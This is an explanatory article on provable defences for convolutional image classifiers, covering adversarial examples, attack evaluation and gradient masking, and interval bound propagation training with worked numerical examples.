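# Provable defences for convolutional networks trained on guaranteed output bounds

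## What does it mean to prove that an image classifier is robust?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute the class through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, often millions of them, until it labels many example pictures correctly. A network that labels new pictures well can still mislabel a picture after a small change to its pixels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that, for every network they studied and every picture they tried, they could find a barely visible change that made the network mislabel it. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

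Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of that spread reduced its accuracy to 0%. Testing a network on noisy pictures therefore reveals very little about its worst case.

A provable defence trains a network so that a program can then prove, for a given picture, that no change within a stated limit alters the network's correct answer. The proof covers even changes that nobody has tried. It applies to one network, one picture and one set of changes, so we need an exact description of all three to know what it establishes.

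### What the network computes

Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, write a classifier as an alternation of two operations. The first is a linear map: every output is a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant. The second is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers by zero, so that ReLU(t) = max(0, t). With x for the picture written as a list of pixel values, the network computes

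z₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), z₂ = ReLU(W₂z₁ + b₂), and so on,

and ends with a linear map that has no ReLU after it. The outputs of that last map are the logits, one raw score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. Without ReLUs the whole chain would collapse into a single linear map and there would be nothing hard to prove.

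Most of the linear maps in a convolutional network are convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and takes a weighted sum at each position. This is still multiplication by a matrix. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) writes the matrix out for a 3×3 kernel on a 4×4 image. The image becomes a list of 16 numbers and the 2×2 output a list of 4, so the matrix has 4 rows and 16 columns. Each row contains the same nine kernel weights, in shifted positions, and zeros everywhere else. For a 32×32 image with a single channel, each row has 1,024 entries, of which at most nine are nonzero. Anything that can be proved about general linear maps therefore holds for convolutions too, and a program can exploit the repeated weights without building the matrix.

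For a picture whose true class is y, the margin against another class i is the logit of y minus the logit of i. A ten-class network has nine margins per picture, and its prediction is correct when all nine are positive. Proving robustness means proving that every margin stays positive under every allowed change to the picture.

### Which changes count

A defence's threat model is the set of image changes it is meant to withstand. Most work on provable defences uses a simple one, in which each pixel value may move up or down by at most ε, the perturbation radius, independently of the others. The allowed images form a box around the original. This box is called a ball in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change to an image by the largest change in any pixel value.

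Image files commonly store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Papers rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that an 8-bit image discards anything finer. A radius of ε = 8/255 lets a stored value of 100 become any of the 17 whole numbers from 92 to 108, a change of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction. A colour picture of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 such values. Counting whole steps only, the box contains up to 17³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with 3,780 digits, which is far too many to check one by one.

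Small changes to an image can do damage because they add up across many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues show this for a single weighted sum with n inputs and weights of average size m. An adversary who changes every input by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the sum by εmn. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the sum shifts by about 96 times the average weight size, although each input changes by only about 3% of its range. Random noise mostly cancels out in such a sum, so it is much less harmful.

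### The worst case as a training target

Training reduces a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which one can write in terms of the margins alone:

L = log(1 + sum of exp(−margin) over the wrong classes).

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the threat model inside this objective. Their training problem is a maximum within a minimum:

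minimise over the weights θ: the average over training pictures (x, y) of [ max of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in the box around x ],

where f is the network with weights θ. The inner maximum is the robust loss. If it is below log 2 (about 0.69) for some picture, then every margin is positive everywhere in the box, and no attack within the threat model can succeed on that picture, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

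Computing the inner maximum is the trouble, since the loss has many separate peaks across the box. Mądry and colleagues search for a high one by projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the box, works out for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, moves every value by a small step α in that direction, clips any value that has left the box back to its edge, and repeats:

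x′ ← clip(x′ + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to x′)).

Adversarial training runs such an attack at each training step and updates the weights on the pictures it finds. For a handful of images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks will rarely do much better than PGD. They also granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist, and a proof of robustness must account for every one of them.

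### Three losses and three accuracies

Everything that follows rests on one chain of inequalities:

loss at an attacked picture ≤ robust loss ≤ loss computed from sound bounds.

The left half holds because an attacked picture is one point in the box, and the maximum over the box cannot be smaller than the value at one of its points. The right half needs a program that computes a sound lower bound for each margin, meaning a number below which the margin cannot fall anywhere in the box. Cross-entropy depends only on the margins and rises whenever one of them falls, so replacing the margins with their lower bounds gives a loss at least as high as that of any allowed picture. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, states these two properties of the loss as the conditions for the upper bound to be valid.

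Suppose a two-class network's single margin has a true minimum of 0.2 over the box. An attack gets the margin down to 0.4, and a verifier, the program that looks for a proof, can show only that it never drops below −0.3. The loss is 0.51 for the attack's margin, 0.60 for the true minimum and 0.85 for the verifier's bound. The picture is robust because the true minimum is positive, so the attack fails, but the verifier can't prove this because its bound is negative.

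Having more than two classes adds a second source of slack. The change that most reduces the margin against "dog" may not be the one that most reduces the margin against "truck", but the upper bound combines the lowest value of each. Even exact margin bounds can therefore overstate the robust loss. The verdict on robustness is still correct, because it only requires each minimum to be positive on its own.

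The same chain orders the accuracies. Replace cross-entropy by a cruder loss that is 0 when all margins are positive and 1 otherwise. This loss also depends only on the margins and never falls when a margin falls, so the inequalities carry over. Averaged over the test pictures, the three losses become three error rates: the share of pictures on which the network errs or an attack succeeds, the share on which some allowed change yields a wrong answer, and the share that the verifier cannot prove safe. Subtracting each from one turns the order round:

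certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical accuracy.

True robust accuracy usually can't be measured directly, but it lies between the accuracy a verifier can prove and the accuracy measured under attack. A stronger verifier raises the first figure, and a stronger attack lowers the second. Standard accuracy, measured on unchanged images, is at least as high as all three.

The chain also distinguishes two approaches to training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes adversarial training as minimising a lower bound on the robust loss, and the original form of certified training as minimising an upper bound. The robust loss can still be high when the lower bound is low, but it cannot exceed the upper bound, so a low upper bound guarantees a low robust loss.

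### The usual test beds

Most of the evidence on certified training comes from small images.

- MNIST, from LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3.
- CIFAR-10, from Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, with radii of 2/255 and 8/255.
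- TinyImageNet, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*, has 100,000 colour images of 64×64 pixels in 200 classes, and the usual radius is only 1/255.

The MNIST radii are much larger than the others, but nearly all the pixels in MNIST images are either ink or blank paper, and a person can still read a digit after a change of that size.

The standard network is CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) added batch normalisation, a rescaling of the values inside the network, after every convolutional and fully connected layer. After training, the rescaling is fixed, so it is another linear map.

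In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained CNN7 by many methods under equal conditions. Two of their CIFAR-10 results at radius 2/255 show how wide the gap between empirical and certified accuracy can be. The PGD-trained network had a standard accuracy of 88.67% and an empirical accuracy of 72.41%, but its certified accuracy was roughly zero. A leading verifier, given 1,000 seconds per picture, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten. Ten pictures are a small sample, and the failure does not show that the network is fragile. Its true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere below 72.41%. A second network, trained on a mixture of attacks and bounds, had a standard accuracy of 78.82%, an empirical accuracy of 67.69% and a certified accuracy of 64.41%. Its standard accuracy is nearly ten points lower than the first network's, but its true robust accuracy on the test set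 is known to within 3.3 points.

### Why training cannot wait for exact answers

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a picture that has an adversarial example in the box. A complete verifier will also always find either a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. An incomplete verifier only computes a lower bound on each margin. If all the bounds are positive, the picture is proven robust, but if any bound is negative, an adversarial example may or may not exist.

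ReLUs make it hard to train with a complete verifier, which would avoid the slack. Once we fix which ReLUs are active, the network reduces to a linear map, and the search for a counterexample becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ such patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found that a clever search could skip most of these patterns, and they proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, whereas a single convolutional layer with 64 channels at 32×32 resolution has 65,536.

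Katz and colleagues also argued that no search can be expected to be fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. They turned 3-SAT, a famous hard problem, into a question about a ReLU network. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". If true is 1 and false is 0, then "not q" is 1 − q, and "q₁ or q₂ or q₃" is 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1 and 0 otherwise. The outputs of n clauses add up to n exactly when every clause is true. A fast method for deciding whether a network's output can reach a given value would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast.

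The original proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the component meant to force the network's real-valued inputs to be 0 or 1 did not work. They replaced it with one that computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that a solution can be checked quickly, by making the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs the thing to check. The result has held up, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) presents it as a standard theorem. Simplifying the network helps surprisingly little. Sälzer and Lange proved hardness for networks with one layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for networks only four neurons wide.

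NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and complete verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. But Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that these verifiers still often cannot resolve challenging properties within reasonable computing budgets. Even a moderately slow verifier is impractical for training, which needs many passes through the data. At 1,000 seconds per picture, a single machine would take about nineteen months to make one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set.

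So the bound used during training has to come from an incomplete verifier that takes little more computation than running the network. The bound must also be differentiable, so that training can adjust the weights to improve it. On an ordinary network, such a bound may be far too loose to prove robustness, but training can find weights that make the bound tight enough for a proof.

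## Why does surviving every known attack not show that a network is robust?

An attack is a search through the box of allowed images for one that the network gets wrong. If the search succeeds, the network is not robust at that picture, and anyone can check this by running the network on the image found. If the search fails, the network may still not be robust, because the search may have missed such an image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that none exists. The empirical accuracy of a fixed network can therefore only fall as people try more attacks on it, and the current figure does not show how far it could fall.

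### Gradients that lead nowhere

PGD and similar attacks use the gradient of the loss to search for adversarial examples. If a defence makes that gradient uninformative, the attacks fail even when just as many adversarial examples exist as before. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, is the best-known early case of a defence that stopped a known attack but not later ones. They trained a network while dividing its logits by a large constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. They then trained a second network to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature, and removed the division at test time. On handwritten digits, the success rate of the attack they tried fell from about 95% to under 0.5%. A year later, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner built attacks that succeeded every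 time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

The arithmetic of the loss explains much of the apparent robustness. In a two-class network, the gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which is 1/(1 + exp(margin)). At a margin of 5, this is about 0.007, which is small but usable. Training at a temperature of 100 tends to make the logits about 100 times larger, which raises the margin to 500 and lowers the probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in. The adversarial examples are still there, because multiplying all logits by 100 doesn't change the network's prediction on any image.

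Large logits can also arise without anyone intending to hide the gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.031, which is almost exactly 8/255, and found that its gradient was zero for nearly every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work again. They also designed a loss that is immune to the problem:

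−(true class's logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

Scaling all the logits scales the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. An attack using the cross-entropy loss left 79.67% of the test images correctly classified, while a version using the new loss left 41.16%. For another network in the same study, the figures were 89.48% and 0.00%.

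Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no proof. They found that seven relied on masked gradients, and their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually flips none of these digits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The designers reported 50% accuracy under attack for the encoding alone and 80% when it was combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues kept the true encoding when they ran the network forwards, but replaced it with a smooth ramp when they computed gradients. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the encoding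 alone and 30% for the combination. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% at the same radius without the encoding, so adding the encoding had made the network weaker. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to the weak attack used in training, which had not prepared the network for a strong one.

Randomness can also make gradients misleading. Another of the defences resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice was a poor guide to the next. The defence kept 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack, and they dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices and reduced the accuracy to 0%. A third defence, PixelDefend, cleaned up each image with a long iterative computation through which gradients vanish or explode.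 An attack using an approximate gradient reduced its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

None of these breaks required a fundamentally new kind of search. They required someone to study the defence and change the attack to suit it, which is what researchers mean by an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
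- an attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger radius does not raise the attack's success rate.

Any of these signs is a good reason to distrust a robustness figure. Their absence is much weaker evidence, because the checklist, like the attacks, can expose a problem but cannot rule one out. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but others began to treat a clean result as proof that a defence did not rely on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued against this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, focusing mainly on defences that inject random noise into the network.

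Defences can fail even when their designers have tested them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than an undefended baseline.

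The designers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it for their own. Others had maximised a loss that did not reliably measure whether the attack succeeded. With such a loss, even a perfect optimiser can finish at an image that the network still classifies correctly, so more steps and restarts do not help. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

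### A standard set of attacks

Croce and Hein argued that designers kept testing their own defences badly, even when they tried to follow published guidelines, and that a fixed test with nothing to tune would at least catch the careless cases. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the defence as failing on that image if any attack succeeds. Two are versions of PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the scale-free loss. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it.

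The two PGD versions also adapt their step size, because PGD with a fixed step size tends to stall after a few iterations, and running it for longer achieves little. They start with steps of 2ε. At intervals, they check whether at least three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, and if not, they halve the step size and restart from the best point so far.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that involved no randomness. For all but one network, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for the remaining one it came within 0.03 percentage points of the reported figure. The drop exceeded 10 points for thirteen networks and 30 points for eight. The accuracy of one MNIST network fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

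AutoAttack has since become a common benchmark, but Croce and Hein offered it only as a minimum test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench covered more than 120 defences and listed the best known accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure, because other attacks sometimes do better.

Defences outside such leaderboards may survive because nobody has seriously attacked them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. They also observe that researchers no longer regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, which leaves little reason to try. Running the code is also hard. They got it to work for only 46 of 211 papers with public code for distinct defences.

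Carlini and colleagues then asked whether language models could break defences. They gave the code of each defence to an agent, a language model that can write and run programs, and asked it to produce adversarial images. They counted a defence as broken if its accuracy on these images fell below half of its standard accuracy. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of 51 real implementations. Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did much worse on these, though it broke 18 of 24 defences from a self-study course that presents published defences in clean, simple code.

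Most of the failures came before any attack had begun. Claude 3.7 Sonnet obtained usable gradients for only 22 of the 51 implementations, and no model broke any of the 16 written for an obsolete version of the software library TensorFlow. The other 40 implementations therefore survived in large part because their code was awkward to work with. Language models have improved greatly since early 2025, so 11 is best read as the minimum number that automated attackers could break now.

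### Checking attacks against exact answers

For small networks, we can find out what an attack missed because a complete verifier can determine whether each image has an adversarial example. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) expressed the search for an adversarial example as linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1.

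Such a variable is needed for each unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input t can be either negative or positive within the box. Suppose that t lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The output s = ReLU(t) then satisfies

s ≥ 0, s ≥ t, s ≤ u·a, s ≤ t − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force s = 0, and when a = 1, the second and fourth force s = t. The constraints thus describe the ReLU exactly, and a solver can work through the possible settings, discarding large groups at once, until it finds an adversarial example or shows that none exists.

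*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example using a handwritten eight, image 1365 of the MNIST test set. A medium-sized convolutional network, trained on output bounds by interval bound propagation (IBP), was attacked using PGD at ε = 0.1, with 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. The network still classified the worst image found as an eight. An exact solver then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify the digit as a two.

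To see why PGD had failed, Gowal and colleagues plotted the loss over the plane that contains the original image, PGD's best attempt and the solver's answer. In that plane, the images that the network classifies as a two occupy only a corner of the allowed region. PGD overshoots this corner because each fixed-size step carries it past an edge, and clipping puts it back elsewhere on the boundary. Unless the steps become small enough, it bounces between the edges and never enters the corner. Over much of the region, the gradient also points away from the solver's answer. No one had masked the gradients, and the solver's answer is an example of the isolated points of high loss that Mądry and colleagues had granted might exist.

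A single image could be an exception, so it matters how often this happens. Tjeng and colleagues studied four versions of a small convolutional network for MNIST, each trained for a different radius with Wong and Kolter's bound-based method. For each version, they determined whether an attack could succeed on each of the 10,000 test images.

| Radius ε | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Images PGD missed |
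|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 114 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 309 |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 976 |

PGD's estimate of robustness was almost exact at the smallest radius but nearly ten percentage points too high at the largest. PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the box. Later attacks such as AutoAttack might well find some of the 976 that PGD missed, but without the exact count nobody would know how many remained.

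### How much an unproven figure is worth

Plain adversarial training has held up much better than the broken defences. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network under attack at 8/255 from 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of their MNIST network by 1.12 points. Several later defences that had claimed to beat adversarial training fell well below it in the same test, including one that dropped from 66.9% to 26.93%. Athalye and colleagues had also failed to undercut the claims for adversarial training. Years of attempts by capable, motivated people are evidence of robustness, but they give no bound on the remaining error.

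In one of the few exact results, Tjeng and colleagues determined which MNIST test images a small adversarially trained network without convolutions classifies correctly under every perturbation up to ε = 0.1. The figure was 90.26%, compared with 90.97% under the PGD attack. Adversarial training can evidently produce real robustness, at least in a network with 400 ReLUs at a small radius.

A failed proof doesn't show that a network is weak, either. Tjeng and colleagues compared exact answers with the bounds from several incomplete verifiers, on networks that hadn't been trained to suit those verifiers. The largest radius the verifiers could certify was on average less than half the true one, so a network robust at 0.1 would get a certificate only up to about 0.05.

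Complete verifiers do not have this slack, but they can run out of time. How long they take can depend heavily on how the network was trained, as two networks with 4,804 ReLUs each show. In the one trained on bounds, an average of 121 ReLUs were unstable at ε = 0.1, and Tjeng and colleagues' solver took 3.5 seconds per image. In the adversarially trained one, 546 were unstable and the solver took 136 seconds. The two networks had almost the same accuracy under PGD, at 95.89% and 95.90%.

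On larger networks the difference in time becomes a difference in what anyone can know. Mao and colleagues report a striking pair of results for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Empirical accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | roughly zero |
| IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |

The two networks have about the same accuracy under attack, and the PGD-trained one is far more accurate on unchanged images. But the PGD-trained network's true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere from zero to 35.93%, while the IBP-trained network's lies within a range of 0.2 points, or 20 test images.

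As at the smaller radius, the "roughly zero" rests on only ten test images, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds. Since only about 36% of all test images survived the attacks, perhaps three or four of those ten could have been certified at all. Mao and colleagues also used different attacks on the two networks, AutoAttack on the first and a combination of PGD and the verifier's own search on the second, though they judge the two to be similar in strength. Judging from how well adversarial training has held up on other networks, I think the 35.93% is probably close to the network's true robust accuracy.

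The accuracy of an IBP-trained network under attack can be bounded without relying on the attacks tried so far. Gowal and colleagues reported an accuracy of 93.88% under PGD for their MNIST network at ε = 0.3, and a certified accuracy of 91.95%. AutoAttack later lowered the first figure to 92.83%, but no attack within the threat model can lower it below 91.95%.

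## How can intervals bound a convolutional network's outputs, and how is it trained on them?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron in a network. It starts from the range of values allowed for each pixel, then computes each layer's bounds from those of the layer before. Matthew Mirman and colleagues first trained networks on such bounds in 2018, and Gowal and colleagues got much better results from the idea in the same year. According to Melis and colleagues, all the leading certified training methods of 2026 combine IBP bounds with attacks.

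### From one layer to the next

Take a single output of a linear layer, s = w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ + b. Suppose that each input zⱼ lies between μⱼ − rⱼ and μⱼ + rⱼ, where μⱼ is the centre of its interval and rⱼ the radius. We can write zⱼ as μⱼ + dⱼ, where the deviation dⱼ is at most rⱼ in size. Then

s = (w₁μ₁ + … + wₙμₙ + b) + (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ).

The first bracket is fixed. The second is largest when every deviation has its full size and the same sign as its weight, which gives |w₁|r₁ + … + |wₙ|rₙ. Reversing all the signs gives the smallest value, which is minus the same number. For the whole layer, therefore,

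μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′.

For a convolutional layer, a program runs the ordinary convolution on the centres, then a second one on the radii, using the absolute values of the kernel weights and no added constant. In the first layer every input radius is ε, so each output's radius is ε times the sum of those absolute values (less at the image border, where the padding is known exactly). Gowal and colleagues use centres and radii for linear layers because this takes two matrix multiplications, whereas using the lower and upper limits directly would take four.

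For a ReLU, the limits themselves are easier to work with. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so the limits l and u become ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). An active ReLU leaves its interval unchanged, an inactive one reduces it to the single value 0, and an unstable one changes it to the range from 0 to u.

The other common parts of a convolutional network need only small additions:

- Batch normalisation, once training is over, multiplies each value by a constant a and adds another constant. The centre goes through the same calculation, and the radius is multiplied by |a|.
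- Average pooling replaces a patch of values by their mean, so it averages the centres and the radii. Max pooling keeps the largest value in a patch. Its lower limit is the largest of the lower limits in the patch, and its upper limit is the largest of the upper limits.
- A skip connection adds an earlier layer's output to a later one's, so the two lower limits add up, and so do the two upper limits.

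All of these follow from the rule, stated by Gowal and colleagues, that a layer's new limits are the smallest and largest values it can output when its inputs vary freely within the previous box.

Soundness follows by induction over the layers. The starting box contains every allowed picture, so the first layer's inputs lie within their limits. If a layer's inputs lie within their limits for every allowed picture, its outputs lie within the layer's new limits, because those cover everything the layer can output for inputs in that range. The guarantee therefore holds through the last layer.

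The proof doesn't require the limits to be tight, and they usually aren't. A layer's box normally contains combinations of values that no allowed picture can produce, and every later layer's limits must allow for those too. In an extreme case, a skip connection could add a layer's output to its exact negative from a later layer. The sum would always be zero, but IBP would give it an interval twice as wide as either output's.

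### A network with three pixels

The same slack appears in a convolutional network small enough to check by hand. Its picture has three pixels, with the values 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The convolution kernel is (1, −1), and two ReLUs follow:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₃).

There are two classes, and the margin is h₁ + h₂ − 0.15. On the unchanged picture both ReLUs output 0.3, so the margin is 0.45 and the prediction is correct. To keep the arithmetic simple, we let pixel values fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

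At ε = 0.1, each output of the convolution has centre 0.3 and radius 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The lower bound on the margin is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.05, which is positive, so IBP certifies the picture.

The true minimum is 0.25. Both ReLUs are active everywhere in the box, so h₁ + h₂ = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₃) = x₁ − x₃. The middle pixel cancels, and x₁ − x₃ cannot fall below 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

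IBP misses the cancellation because it doesn't track the pixel the two units share. h₁ can be as low as 0.1 only if the middle pixel is 0.5, and h₂ can be that low only if the pixel is 0.3. No picture can satisfy both conditions, but IBP computes its bound as if both held.

At ε = 0.2 this slack prevents IBP from certifying the picture. The convolution outputs now lie between −0.1 and 0.7, the ReLUs cut this to the range from 0 to 0.7, and the lower bound on the margin becomes 0 + 0 − 0.15 = −0.15. The picture is still robust, because h₁ + h₂ is never less than x₁ − x₃, which is at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The margin is therefore at least 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05. In this network IBP can certify any radius below 0.1125, while the picture is robust at any radius below 0.225.

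The factor of two comes from taking absolute values too early. While both ReLUs are active, the two layers form one linear map on the three pixels with weights (1, 0, −1), whose absolute values sum to 2. IBP takes absolute values in each layer before multiplying, which gives (1, 2, 1) and a sum of 4. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, a 2026 paper on training networks with such bounds, explains that interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between a layer's inputs and that the overestimates grow from layer to layer. Linear relaxations track shared inputs but require more computation.

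### From limits to a loss

Gowal and colleagues bound the margin between the true class's logit and another class's by treating it as a single weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values. The weights are the true class's row of the last matrix minus the other class's row. Subtracting the rows first and applying the interval rule once gives a tighter bound than subtracting the upper limit of the other class's logit from the lower limit of the true class's, with no significant extra computation.

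Suppose the true class's logit in the three-pixel network is 2h₁ + h₂ − 0.15 and the other class's is h₁, which gives the same margin as before. At ε = 0.1, the first logit is at least 0.15 and the second is at most 0.5. Subtracting these limits gives a lower bound of −0.35, which no longer certifies the prediction. The bound is loose because it uses the lowest value of h₁ in one logit and the highest in the other. Merging the subtraction into the last layer gives h₁ + h₂ − 0.15, which restores the lower bound of 0.05.

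To train on such bounds, Gowal and colleagues construct worst-case logits by setting the true class's logit to its lower bound and every other logit to its upper bound. They then apply cross-entropy to these logits as if they were the network's real output. With a merged last layer, the equivalent is to set the true class's logit to 0 and each other class's logit to minus the lower bound on the true class's margin over that class, since cross-entropy depends only on the margins.

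The result is an upper bound on the robust loss, because cross-entropy rises whenever a margin falls and no margin can fall below IBP's bound. In the three-pixel network at ε = 0.1, the loss is 0.49 on the unchanged picture and 0.58 on the worst allowed one, and the loss computed from IBP's bound is 0.67.

Training also requires the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights. The bounds come from additions, multiplications, absolute values and ReLUs, which all have derivatives except at isolated points, so ordinary backpropagation works. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes IBP training as training an enlarged ReLU network that includes the bound calculation.

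In the three-pixel network at ε = 0.1, changing the second kernel weight from −1 to −0.9 raises the lower bound from 0.05 to 0.12. Of this gain, 0.05 comes from higher centres and 0.02 from smaller radii. The gain from smaller radii is typical of IBP. A weight w applied to an input of radius r contributes |w|r to the output's radius, so moving the weight towards zero always narrows the output interval, and narrows it more when r is larger. This may help explain why Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer kernels of their trained networks were extremely sparse, with most weights close to zero. They concluded that IBP strongly limits what a network of a given size can learn, so larger networks are often preferable.

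At ε = 0.2, the kernel of the same network gets no gradient. Both lower limits are −0.1 before the ReLUs and 0 after them, and a slight change to the kernel leaves them at 0, so the bound stays at −0.15. A real network has some negative weights in its last layer, so the bound also depends on the upper limits and part of the gradient remains. But the example shows how training can get stuck if it starts at the full radius, and why starting with a small one helps.

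### The training recipe

Gowal and colleagues minimise a mixture of two losses:

κ × (cross-entropy on the unchanged picture) + (1 − κ) × (cross-entropy on the worst-case logits).

The weight κ starts at 1, so that the network first learns to classify unchanged pictures, and then falls steadily to 0.5 or to 0. The researchers tried both end values and kept the better result. Over the same period, ε rises steadily from 0 to its final value. When ε is 0, the worst-case logits equal the ordinary ones. The CIFAR-10 schedule had 5,000 steps of ordinary training, 50,000 steps of rising ε and 45,000 steps at the final ε, for a total of 3,200 epochs, or passes through the training set.

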